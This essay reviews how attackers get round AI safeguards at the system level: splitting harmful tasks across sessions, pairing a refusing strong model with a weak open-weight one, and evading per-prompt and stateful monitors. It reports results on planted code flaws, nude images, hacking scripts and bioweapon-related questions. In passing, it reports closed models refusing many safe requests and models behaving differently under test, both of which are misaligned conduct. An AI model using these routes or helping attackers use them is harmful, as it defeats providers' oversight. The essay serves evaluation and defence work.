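# Ways around the model: system-level misuse routes and the limits of testing AI models alone

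## Testing a model and testing the service around it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Most people use one through a product that a company has built around it. In *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, defines the model as the trained network with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the system as what results when somebody integrates that network into something larger. GPT-5, for example, is a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Here, a deployed system means the model together with its filters, accounts, monitoring, fine-tuning service and access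 rules.

Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the context where it will be used, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with safety work on the most advanced AI, which typically looks at traits of the model that hold across applications, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) likewise finds that many evaluations examine models or single components and pay less attention to how the components affect one another. A model-centric evaluation is a safety test of a single model, and two kinds have become standard before a release.

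### The two standard tests

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help, from refusal training to account bans. Developers often run capability evaluations with the safeguards off, on a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. In a refusal test, testers send the finished model requests that the developer's rules forbid and count how often it complies. Testers may also try wordings meant to defeat the refusals, which is called testing for jailbreaks, and the people who do this are called a red team.

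In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for two versions of its model Claude Opus 5 on a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. Only the first result would still be reassuring if the refusals failed.

A low capability score therefore supports a strong conclusion, provided the testers got the model's best work out of it. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do: benchmarks miss risks from new domains and novel tasks, and models increasingly behave differently when a task looks like a test. A high score supports a more limited conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown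 security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them for an attack, without a human directing each step. OpenAI released the model and strengthened the protections around it. The company could tell from the score how much misuse the safeguards would have to prevent, but not whether they could prevent it.

Refusal tests roughly measure how much effort it takes to get a model to comply with a malicious request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking one took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking the other. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A good result therefore means that an attack takes more effort. A red team that finds nothing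 has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access.

Even the refusal score depends partly on the service around the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation, than through the programming interface (API) without those instructions. The test also uses only requests that a tester recognises as forbidden, so it doesn't measure what an attacker can obtain with requests that nobody would think to forbid.

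On paper, developers go further than these two tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' published safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are added, and afterwards either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

### The layers of a deployed service

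The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model further on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests, and on scores that people or other models give its answers, until it declines such requests. Filters then check incoming messages and outgoing answers. Account monitoring covers a longer period. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of a user whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks. The provider can flag that user as high-risk, then send a warning, temporarily reduce access or impose a ban. Monitoring that judges a request together with earlier ones is called stateful monitoring.

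Identity checks tie an account to a person or an organisation, as banks' "Know Your Customer" checks do. They can also support identity linkage, the service's ability to tell that several accounts belong to one person or group. Access tiers give different users different levels of access. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

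AISI sorts these measures into four groups in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Model safeguards, such as safety training, are part of the model. An earlier AISI post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines the other three. System safeguards stop people who already have access from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards stop potential misusers from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. The table applies these definitions to the layers above.

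| Layer | What it mainly acts on | AISI group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Model |
| Input and output filters | A message or an answer | System |
| Account monitoring | The history of one account | System |
| Bans | One account | Access |
| Identity checks | The person or organisation behind an account | Access |
| Access tiers | Classes of vetted users | Access |
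| Rapid repair of newly found weaknesses | Any of the layers above | Maintenance |

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. AISI judges that system, access and maintenance safeguards then become largely infeasible, and that model safeguards become much harder to maintain because users can train the model to stop refusing.

Providers of hosted models usually rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, another still holds. Making the layers independent is difficult. For example, a request that looks innocent passes both refusal training and a filter on single messages, so the two layers fail together.

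### Four routes around the tested safeguard

A bypass route is a way to get harmful help from a service without defeating the safeguard that was tested. Four recur in the research, and each has a harmless everyday counterpart.

Fine-tuning services let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. A travel agency might use its old letters to teach a model the house style. The developer's release tests never covered the resulting model, and the training may have changed more than style. AISI therefore advises testing again after significant changes to a system, such as the opening of a fine-tuning API.

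In another route, called decomposition, a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, submits them in separate sessions and combines the answers. Similarly, if someone planning a surprise party orders a cake from one shop, balloons from another and a room from a hotel, no supplier has enough information to guess the occasion.

When the best model refuses a request, an attacker can turn to a less capable model that does not refuse. The attacker may also combine the two, asking the stronger model only for difficult parts of the task that look harmless on their own.

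The last route is to use many accounts. A family with four library cards can borrow far more books than one card allows without exceeding the limit on any card. The librarian would have to connect the cards, by address for example, to notice. Similarly, a provider that monitors each account closely can miss misuse spread across several accounts if it cannot link them.

### Is safety a property of the model?

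The theoretical case against relying on checks of single answers dates from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which treats censorship as a function. The function passes a text *x* unchanged if *x* belongs to *P*, the set of texts that the provider permits, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal.

Now take a harmful text *w* made of parts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that specifies how they fit together, so that *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). Every part can belong to *P* even though *w* does not. If a user obtains the parts in separate conversations, the filter judges each one without access to the other parts or to *S*. It correctly allows every part, and the user still ends up with *w*. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this. Glukhov and colleagues note a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison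 a human being through acts that each seem innocent to the robot performing them.

They also present two results about checks on a single text. The first uses Rice's theorem from computability theory, by which no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter meant to catch all harmful programs would have to be such an algorithm. The second shows that a provider cannot tell by inspecting an output whether it carries forbidden content if the recipient may hold a key to it that the provider lacks.

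Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs establish less about practice than the word "impossible" suggests. Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. The argument from composition needs a user who already knows *S* and knows which harmless requests will yield useful parts. For example, any dangerous text can be assembled from the letters of the alphabet, but only by someone who knows what to spell. How much an attacker gains therefore has to be measured case by case. Glukhov and colleagues recommend handling the problem as computer security handles other unsolvable ones, with access controls and user monitoring, both of which lie outside the model.

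Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes a similar recommendation from a broader premise. In Glukhov's argument, someone who saw the whole could recognise it as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to cases where the model's entire output is innocuous. A phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into opening something dangerous) is an ordinary email, and the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model drafting the message has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. In their view, better defences operate where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

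They also argue that it is easier to judge whether an account has broken the rules than whether a single query has, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to go on, and sometimes a real attack that reveals the intent. They conceded in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

Some experimental evidence from a neighbouring field supports the general idea that context changes a safety verdict. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The advice was rated safe (5 out of 7) when the rater had no information about the user, but somewhat unsafe (3 out of 7) when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. No panel of human experts checked the ratings, and the users were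 people seeking advice, not attackers, so the numbers do not carry over to misuse, though the direction of the effect is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

### The reply from capability

Narayanan and Kapoor grant exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they do not call red teaming or refusal training useless. O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

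The best reason to keep testing models is that no misuse route, including the use of many accounts or sessions, can extract an ability the model lacks. Clifford made this point about GPT-4, writing that its factual mistakes put "a cap" on its use in cyberattacks.

Fine-tuning can raise the cap, so a capability test holds only for the versions it covered. The cap also limits only the model's contribution, while the outcome depends on the attacker's skill and any other models and tools available. The cap has also risen over time. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part of making a biological weapon was the practical work in the laboratory. By December 2025, AISI was reporting systems up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This makes the claim that models only repeat what a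 search engine finds less reassuring. It also strengthens the claim about context, since troubleshooting questions are mostly the ordinary questions of biologists. Testing the model alone was often enough to reach a conclusion when capability was low, but with a model like Astra the conclusion depends on the service.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A route matters for risk only if it provides misuse uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a given model than with what they already had. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three forms of uplift, measured against attackers who use little or no AI: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach bigger and better-defended victims. A test that scores success on one task measures only the first of these.

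Marginal risk is the corresponding idea for a whole release. It is the risk that a model adds to that posed by existing models and other technologies, taking existing defences into account. Using a framework of this kind, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The judgment about vulnerability detection predates Astra by more than two years and would need redoing with current open models.

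How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose that each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the release before it. Each increase looks minor, but together they add ten points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers use different baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing each release with the last is bad policy for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

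The question for each case is whether testing only the model would have led to a different conclusion. Answering it requires a threat model, meaning an explicit account of who the attacker is, what they can use, what they want and what the defender can see. Sometimes the conclusion would have been the same, because an attacker gains very little by getting around the safeguards if the helpful-only version cannot do the task or a free open-weight model already does it just as well.

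## Combining two models that each pass a safety test (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024)

Glukhov's argument from composition leaves open how often splitting a task would help an attacker. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first systematic experiment on this question in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), and gave their attacker a second model. They collected their data in April and May 2024. Newer models have since replaced every model they used, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The experiment's design matters more, because it exposes a gap in the common inference that a model is safe if it refuses harmful requests.

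In Glukhov's version, a single censored model answers everything, so every part of the task has to look harmless. With a second model that doesn't refuse, only the difficult parts have to look harmless. Suppose someone who can't compose wants a rude song, and the composer they ask won't write rude lyrics. The composer can write the tune without breaking that rule, and the customer can add the words. Jones and colleagues divide the work between models in the same way, giving the strong model the hard but harmless parts and the weak model the easy but harmful ones.

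### The threat model

The attacker has a set of models *M*. Each model *m* in the set takes a prompt *x* and returns an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A success test *r*(*o*) equals 1 if the output is what the attacker wants, such as a working malicious program, and 0 otherwise.

At turn *n* the attacker has a transcript of all earlier turns, τ = {(*m*₁, *x*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₁)}, and uses it to pick the next prompt and the next model:

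*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

The chosen model returns *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ). The attacker succeeds if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1. Otherwise, they try again, and they fail if they have not succeeded within *N* turns.

The usual safety test is the special case in which *M* contains one model. Adding a second model doesn't make an attacker who chooses well worse off, since they can ignore it, and it helps most when the two models have different strengths. In the version published under the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) add an explicit definition, under which a model is safe with respect to a malicious task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself. Two models can then both be safe for different reasons, one because it refuses the task and the other because it isn't capable enough to do it.

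The formalism has to limit the attacker's own ability, or it becomes trivial. Otherwise, someone who can already write the malicious program could have any model copy it out, and this would count as misuse. Jones and colleagues name two situations in which the limit is realistic. In the first, the attacker wants to automate the work, and so must fix one strategy in advance instead of stepping in on each task. In the second, no human can do the task. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

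The formalism also includes no defender, so it covers what the attacker wants and can use, but not what the provider of the strong model can see.

### Code with a planted flaw

In the largest study, the attacker wants a useful program that contains a particular security flaw. Someone might contribute such code to an open-source project to exploit the flaw later. The researchers created 300 tasks by having Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, write 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and three possible flaws for each.

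The three strong models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of size. The five weak models, all open-weight, were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), plus Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, both from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the results. An attempt succeeded only if GPT-4 judged that the program worked without further changes and contained the flaw.

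The table gives success rates in per cent. In the column for split tasks, one model did both the harmless and the harmful part.

| Model | Alone, single request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
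| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama 2 70B with Opus is the most striking case and best fits the paper's title. Either model alone would have passed a test on these tasks (Opus had no successes), but together they succeeded on more than 40% of them. Mistral 7B doubled its success rate, but it was hardly safe to begin with, since it completed a quarter of the tasks alone. The evidence for Mixtral is weak. Its success rate rose by six percentage points with Opus, but each of the two rates has a standard error of more than two and a half points, and with Haiku it did slightly worse than alone. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because these standard errors are calculated as if the 300 tasks were independent, when they come in threes built on the same question.

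### Did the second model help, or the splitting?

Models often do better when they take a task in steps, so splitting the task could by itself explain why the pair outperforms a single request to the weak model. The column for split tasks controls for this by giving the weak model's success rate when it does both parts alone. Llama 2 70B succeeded 3.3% of the time when it did both parts, and 42.7% when Opus did the harmless part and nothing else changed. For the two Mistral models, splitting the task without a stronger partner lowered the success rate.

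Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2.0% of the direct requests, but it refused 46.3% of them, so its low score reflects refusals as well as lack of skill. Describing the pair as a strong model that refuses and a weak model that lacks the skill therefore seems too simple. But when Llama worked from its own draft, it refused only 3.0% of the time and still succeeded just 3.3% of the time. With Opus's draft, it refused 1.7% of the time and succeeded 42.7% of the time. Since the refusal rate barely changed between those two conditions, the increase in success must come from the quality of the draft.

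Llama 2 13B, by contrast, refused 97.3% of direct requests and 83.7% even when given a draft from Opus, so its low scores are poor evidence of what it could do if someone trained it not to refuse.

### Images, hacking scripts and simulated manipulation

The image study paired OpenAI's DALL-E 3, as the strong model, with the open-weight Stable Diffusion v1.5 to produce realistic nude images of adults in specified scenes. DALL-E 3 refuses to make such images, and Stable Diffusion made them badly. On three sets of 100 scenes, Stable Diffusion's best success rates alone were 4%, 2% and 12%, while the pair reached 14%, 30% and 54%. The researchers, rather than a model, graded the images in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

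The 130 hacking tasks had no obvious way to divide the work, so the researchers had the weak model generate related harmless tasks for the strong one. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.3% to 5.4%, which could be due to chance. Haiku, which refused most of the direct requests, improved from 3.8% to 10.8% when it filled both roles, so on these tasks, splitting up the work could by itself weaken a model's refusals.

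The last study tested how well models could write tweets that would lower a particular user's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 played the users, based on old tweets from accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation, so the results are not evidence about persuading real people. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time alone, 68.0% in the split baseline and 71.7% with Opus, so most of the improvement came from splitting. Opus contributed more when the tweets had to work on two users at once. The success rate was then 33.7% with Opus and 25.3% in the split baseline.

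### Does the danger grow with stronger models?

Jones and colleagues expect combining models to work better as models improve, because success tended to rise with the ability of both partners. In the code study, Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models. But the trend is much clearer for the weak partner than for the strong one. Moving from the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 2 quadrupled the success rate with Opus, while replacing Haiku with Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success rate from 39.0% to 42.7%, a difference within the margin of error. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found that larger models within two open-weight families gave more useful help with split tasks, though the models used as judges agreed poorly with one another.

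### How much of the gain would survive outside the experiment?

The data favour the pair in at least one respect, because Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions that it then helped to answer, and a model can probably solve most of the exercises it writes. Requests from real attackers might be messier. The researchers concede that their synthetic questions vary a little less than human ones would, but they don't believe this caused the gains.

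GPT-4 also graded the programs by reading them, without running them. The researchers used a model because experts would have had to check 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They argue that grading errors should affect the pair and the single models alike, since the same weak model writes the final version in both conditions. This is only partly convincing, because a final version built on Opus's draft inherits its tidy code, and a grader that favours tidiness would score it higher. Still, such a bias would have to be very large to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, and the image results, which people graded, also favour the pair.

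A more serious doubt is whether the attacker needed Opus. In the code study, Opus supplied secure, working answers to programming exercises, and many of those answers could have come from a textbook, a search engine or a competent programmer. The experiment did not test drafts from such sources or from a different weak model. Haiku's drafts worked almost as well as Opus's, which suggests that the help was not very scarce. The measured gain is therefore a poor estimate of misuse uplift, because it compares the pair with the weak model working alone, and few real attackers would have no other help.

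The code tasks only loosely fit the assumption of a limited attacker, because a skilled programmer can write the program and plant the flaw without any model. Using the two models together would let such a programmer work faster and produce more, which can matter a great deal to someone targeting hundreds of projects, but the study measured success per task, not the cost or scale of an attack.

These doubts are all reasons to think that the measured gain overstates Opus's contribution to real misuse, but it may also understate it. The attack strategies were simple and fixed in advance, and Jones and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what combinations can do. An attacker who adapted each request to the previous answer might get more out of the strong model. The uplift that Opus gave attackers in 2024 could therefore have been larger or smaller than the 40-point gain.

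### What later tests found

The later tests change the tasks as well as the models, so they are not strict replications. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the original because strong models released soon afterwards answered its published example tasks without refusing, so an attacker would not need to split them. It also notes that the original never compared combining models with established jailbreaks. On harder questions that strong models do refuse, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the approach still worked on models up to GPT-5, although the gain was generally smaller when the attacker's own model was better. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also refused far less often after a task was split, and most of the remaining failures came from inability.

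Some of the best evidence on the mechanism comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different question. The researchers gave two recent open-weight models known software flaws to exploit, sometimes with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these routinely. The researchers scored success by running the result, not by having a model judge it. Security experts had rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning that less work remained to turn it into an attack. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the proof of concept and 26 with it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. At level 3, which had 24 tasks, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 and MiMo from 11 to 18.

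So a good intermediate product can improve the results of a model that doesn't refuse, and the measure used here is much more reliable than GPT-4's reading of code. But the demonstrations came from the benchmark's reference material, not from a model that refuses. At level 4 they were also nearly finished attacks, not harmless subtasks. And the open-weight models already solved about half or more of these tasks unaided, while Llama 2 70B had solved one in fifty of the separate set it was given. Saebo and colleagues found that the three open-weight models in their main comparison rarely refused and had higher success rates than the closed ones, on both risky and safe requests. An attacker doing this kind of work now has less reason to bring in a strong model that refuses.

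### "This model is safe because it refuses"

A refusal test measures *p*(S), the attacker's success rate with the strong model alone. If that model refuses perfectly and never produces an output with *r*(*o*) = 1, *p*(S) is zero. The harm that the strong model adds depends on the difference *p*(W, S) − *p*(W), where *p*(W, S) is the success rate with both models and *p*(W) is the rate with the weak model alone. A *p*(S) of zero does not limit this difference, which was 40.7 percentage points with Opus and Llama 2 70B.

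A model can refuse harmful requests and still contribute to harm. One genuine example is enough to show this, so the doubts about graders and synthetic data don't undermine the point. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They argue that however well a model resists hostile prompts, an attacker can infer harmful information from its answers to questions that have both innocent and harmful uses.

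How much the gap matters varies by task. Refusal still protects against misuse when the difficult step is recognisably dangerous, because the attacker has no harmless version of that step to request. It protects least when the difficult step is ordinary skilled work, since a developer could close the route only by having the model refuse ordinary work too. Some models already do this to a degree. Of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

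In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious output, with any later harm blamed on the attacker. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it corrects harmful text without objecting, while a new strong model would be safe even if combining it with existing open-weight models made unprecedented harm possible. They prefer to treat safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models. Taken strictly, that standard means compilers and textbooks would also count as unsafe. They seem aware of this, since they note that a model that could only explain information clearly might still help an attacker, and they want developers to weigh such risks against the benefits. Weighing them requires a comparison with available substitutes, which their own experiment didn't include.

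A verdict about combinations can also become outdated. If somebody publishes a better weak model, *p*(W, S) may rise even though the strong model has not changed. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with new models for as long as it is in use.

Examining the whole service would be of limited help here because the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, so the provider of the strong model receives only the harmless requests. Jones and colleagues suggest placing defences where harmful output arrives, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for phishing. For example, a site that hosts code could scan uploads for planted flaws. This would be expensive and would not catch a script that the attacker runs privately. Monitoring accounts would also reveal little. In the code study, the strong model received one request per task, each an ordinary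 programming exercise, so even a complete record of the account would have looked harmless.

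## Harmful tasks split across separate sessions (Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, 2025)

Many harmful projects need more than the one request to a strong model per task used in the code study. If someone asks a dozen related questions in a dozen sessions, a provider that keeps records of them might recognise a purpose that no single question reveals. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much the answers help such an attacker and how well the provider can detect the questions. They call their method for building tests of this kind Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD).

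As in the 2024 study of hacking scripts, a weak model writes harmless-looking questions, a strong model answers each one separately, and the weak model then uses the answers. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses adds a defender who can look at everything one user has asked, in any session. The defender wins by flagging that user before the task is complete, without making the service useless for everyone else.

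### Questions that are too easy or too mild

Brown and colleagues find two faults in existing tests, one of which is that some questions are too easy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solves more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. A strong model that complies with one of these requests therefore usually gives the attacker nothing they couldn't get from the small model.

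Other questions, such as those in WMDP, are too mild. This multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks deliberately covers the background to dangerous work and not the most dangerous details. As with the example tasks from 2024, an attacker would not need to split these questions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing.

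A useful question must therefore be one that a weak model can't answer, a safeguarded strong model refuses, and a strong model without safeguards can answer. To find such questions, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions into more dangerous ones, then applied a filter for each of the three conditions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidate questions | 4,800 |
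| Several strong models that don't refuse all agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper is inconsistent about the starting number, and its appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates. By either count, at most about 1% were kept.

The last filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Random guessing among four options would have removed only about 37%, so the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B, must have answered many of them correctly without guessing. For most of these questions, a free model could therefore supply most of what Claude's refusal withheld, at least when the user had a list of possible answers to choose from.

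The 50 remaining questions do seem to be hard because they require ability in biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on them rose closely with general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions). The answer key is less reliable, because an answer counts as correct if several strong models agreed on it, and models trained on much the same text can share a mistake. A few shared mistakes would probably not change which attack looks best, but they would make the scores a poor guide to whether anyone could act on the answers.

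### Results by model

Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. GPT-5 would have easily passed a refusal test, and a red team using only standard jailbreaks would have found it fairly robust.

The other models don't show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly under the best of four established jailbreaks and under the better of two versions of decomposition. Each method could use up to twelve requests to the strong model per question.

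| Strong model | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 64.0 |

An ordinary jailbreak also did at least as well as decomposition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so most of the differences in the table mean little. The only large difference in favour of decomposition is on GPT-5. The results only partly fit the idea that decomposition matters most where jailbreaks work worst, since an attacker who can get a direct answer has no reason to split up the task. GPT-5 fits, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the direct questions and resisted jailbreaks better than any other model here except GPT-5, and decomposition still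 gained nothing over the best jailbreak.

An attacker who splits a question also loses some of the strong model's knowledge. On WMDP, where strong models don't refuse, decomposition scored lower than asking directly. On BSD, more sub-questions raised the score when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when the weak model did, so the benefit comes from the strong model's knowledge. The gains were smaller on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

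Some newer models also refuse some of the sub-questions, at least in part. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the neutral-looking sub-questions in their study and fully refused 2%. Its answers were still among the more useful ones after a second model combined them, because a partial refusal often contains a partial answer.

### How much of the score is uplift?

For Brown and colleagues, misuse uplift is the success rate with both models minus the rate with the weak model alone, the same difference as in the code study:

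uplift = *p*(W, S) − *p*(W)

Their main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores close to chance, which is 25% with four options. The uplift for GPT-5 is therefore about 50.6 − 25 = 25.6 percentage points. Subtracting GPT-5's own 1.3% instead would overstate the uplift at 49 points, because an attacker whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess. A stricter baseline lets Qwen write the sub-questions and answer them itself. Qwen then scores between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on how many it writes, which leaves an uplift of 17 to 23 points.

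Guessing also affects what a score of 50.6% means. If the attacker knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which equals 0.506 when *k* ≈ 0.34. On this simple model, GPT-5's help gave the attacker the answers to about a third of the questions, and the other correct answers were lucky guesses.

The comparison with jailbreaks also favors decomposition. Decomposition ends with the weak model choosing an option, so it gets some questions right by guessing even when GPT-5 was no help. A refused jailbreak apparently scores zero, which would explain why the jailbreak score of 18.7% is below the 25% expected by chance. If every failed jailbreak was a refusal and the attacker had guessed on those questions, the jailbreak score would have been about 39% (18.7 + 81.3/4). That would cut decomposition's lead from 32 points to about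 12, which is too small to distinguish reliably from noise with only 50 questions.

The choice of weak model matters even more. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models, using six sub-questions each. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, an uplift of zero, give or take six points. Help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5's help, but it had refused many of the direct questions, so much of that gain may only make up for refusals that an attacker could train away. The researchers spent less effort tuning these runs, so a more careful attacker might gain more.

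A test of GPT-5 alone would have missed help that raised the score of an attacker with a small model by about 20 points. The same help made no measurable difference on these questions for an attacker with Qwen3-235B, which anyone could download in 2025. Newer open-weight models would presumably narrow the gap further. The researchers can rerun their filters with a better weak model and look for harder questions, but each set measures uplift only relative to the free models available at the time.

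The filters also raise the measured uplift. They keep questions that strong models answer unanimously and discard those that the weak model gets right, which selects for the largest possible gap between the two. This is sensible for comparing attacks, since a test with no gap would show no differences, but it means that the 26 points do not estimate how often GPT-5 would help with a real attacker's questions. The weak model could also read four possible answers while deciding what to ask, and real attackers don't start with those.

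### One prompt or a whole history

Brown and colleagues mixed prompts derived from BSD questions with prompts derived from the mild WMDP questions and measured how well a filter could tell them apart. Their metric was AUC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect filter scores 1.

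Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter that judged each prompt by itself, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split questions. Further training on a fifth of the prompts raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but that training assumes a provider knows more about its attackers than it probably would. A well-made sub-question looks like one a student would ask, without the odd wording usually found in a jailbreak.

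The stateful version keeps a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts and gives it to the classifier with every new prompt. A list of the latest prompts would soon lose the evidence as ordinary requests replaced it. With the list of suspicious prompts, the trained Llama Guard's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Using a history therefore seems to require a model that can reason about how the prompts fit together.

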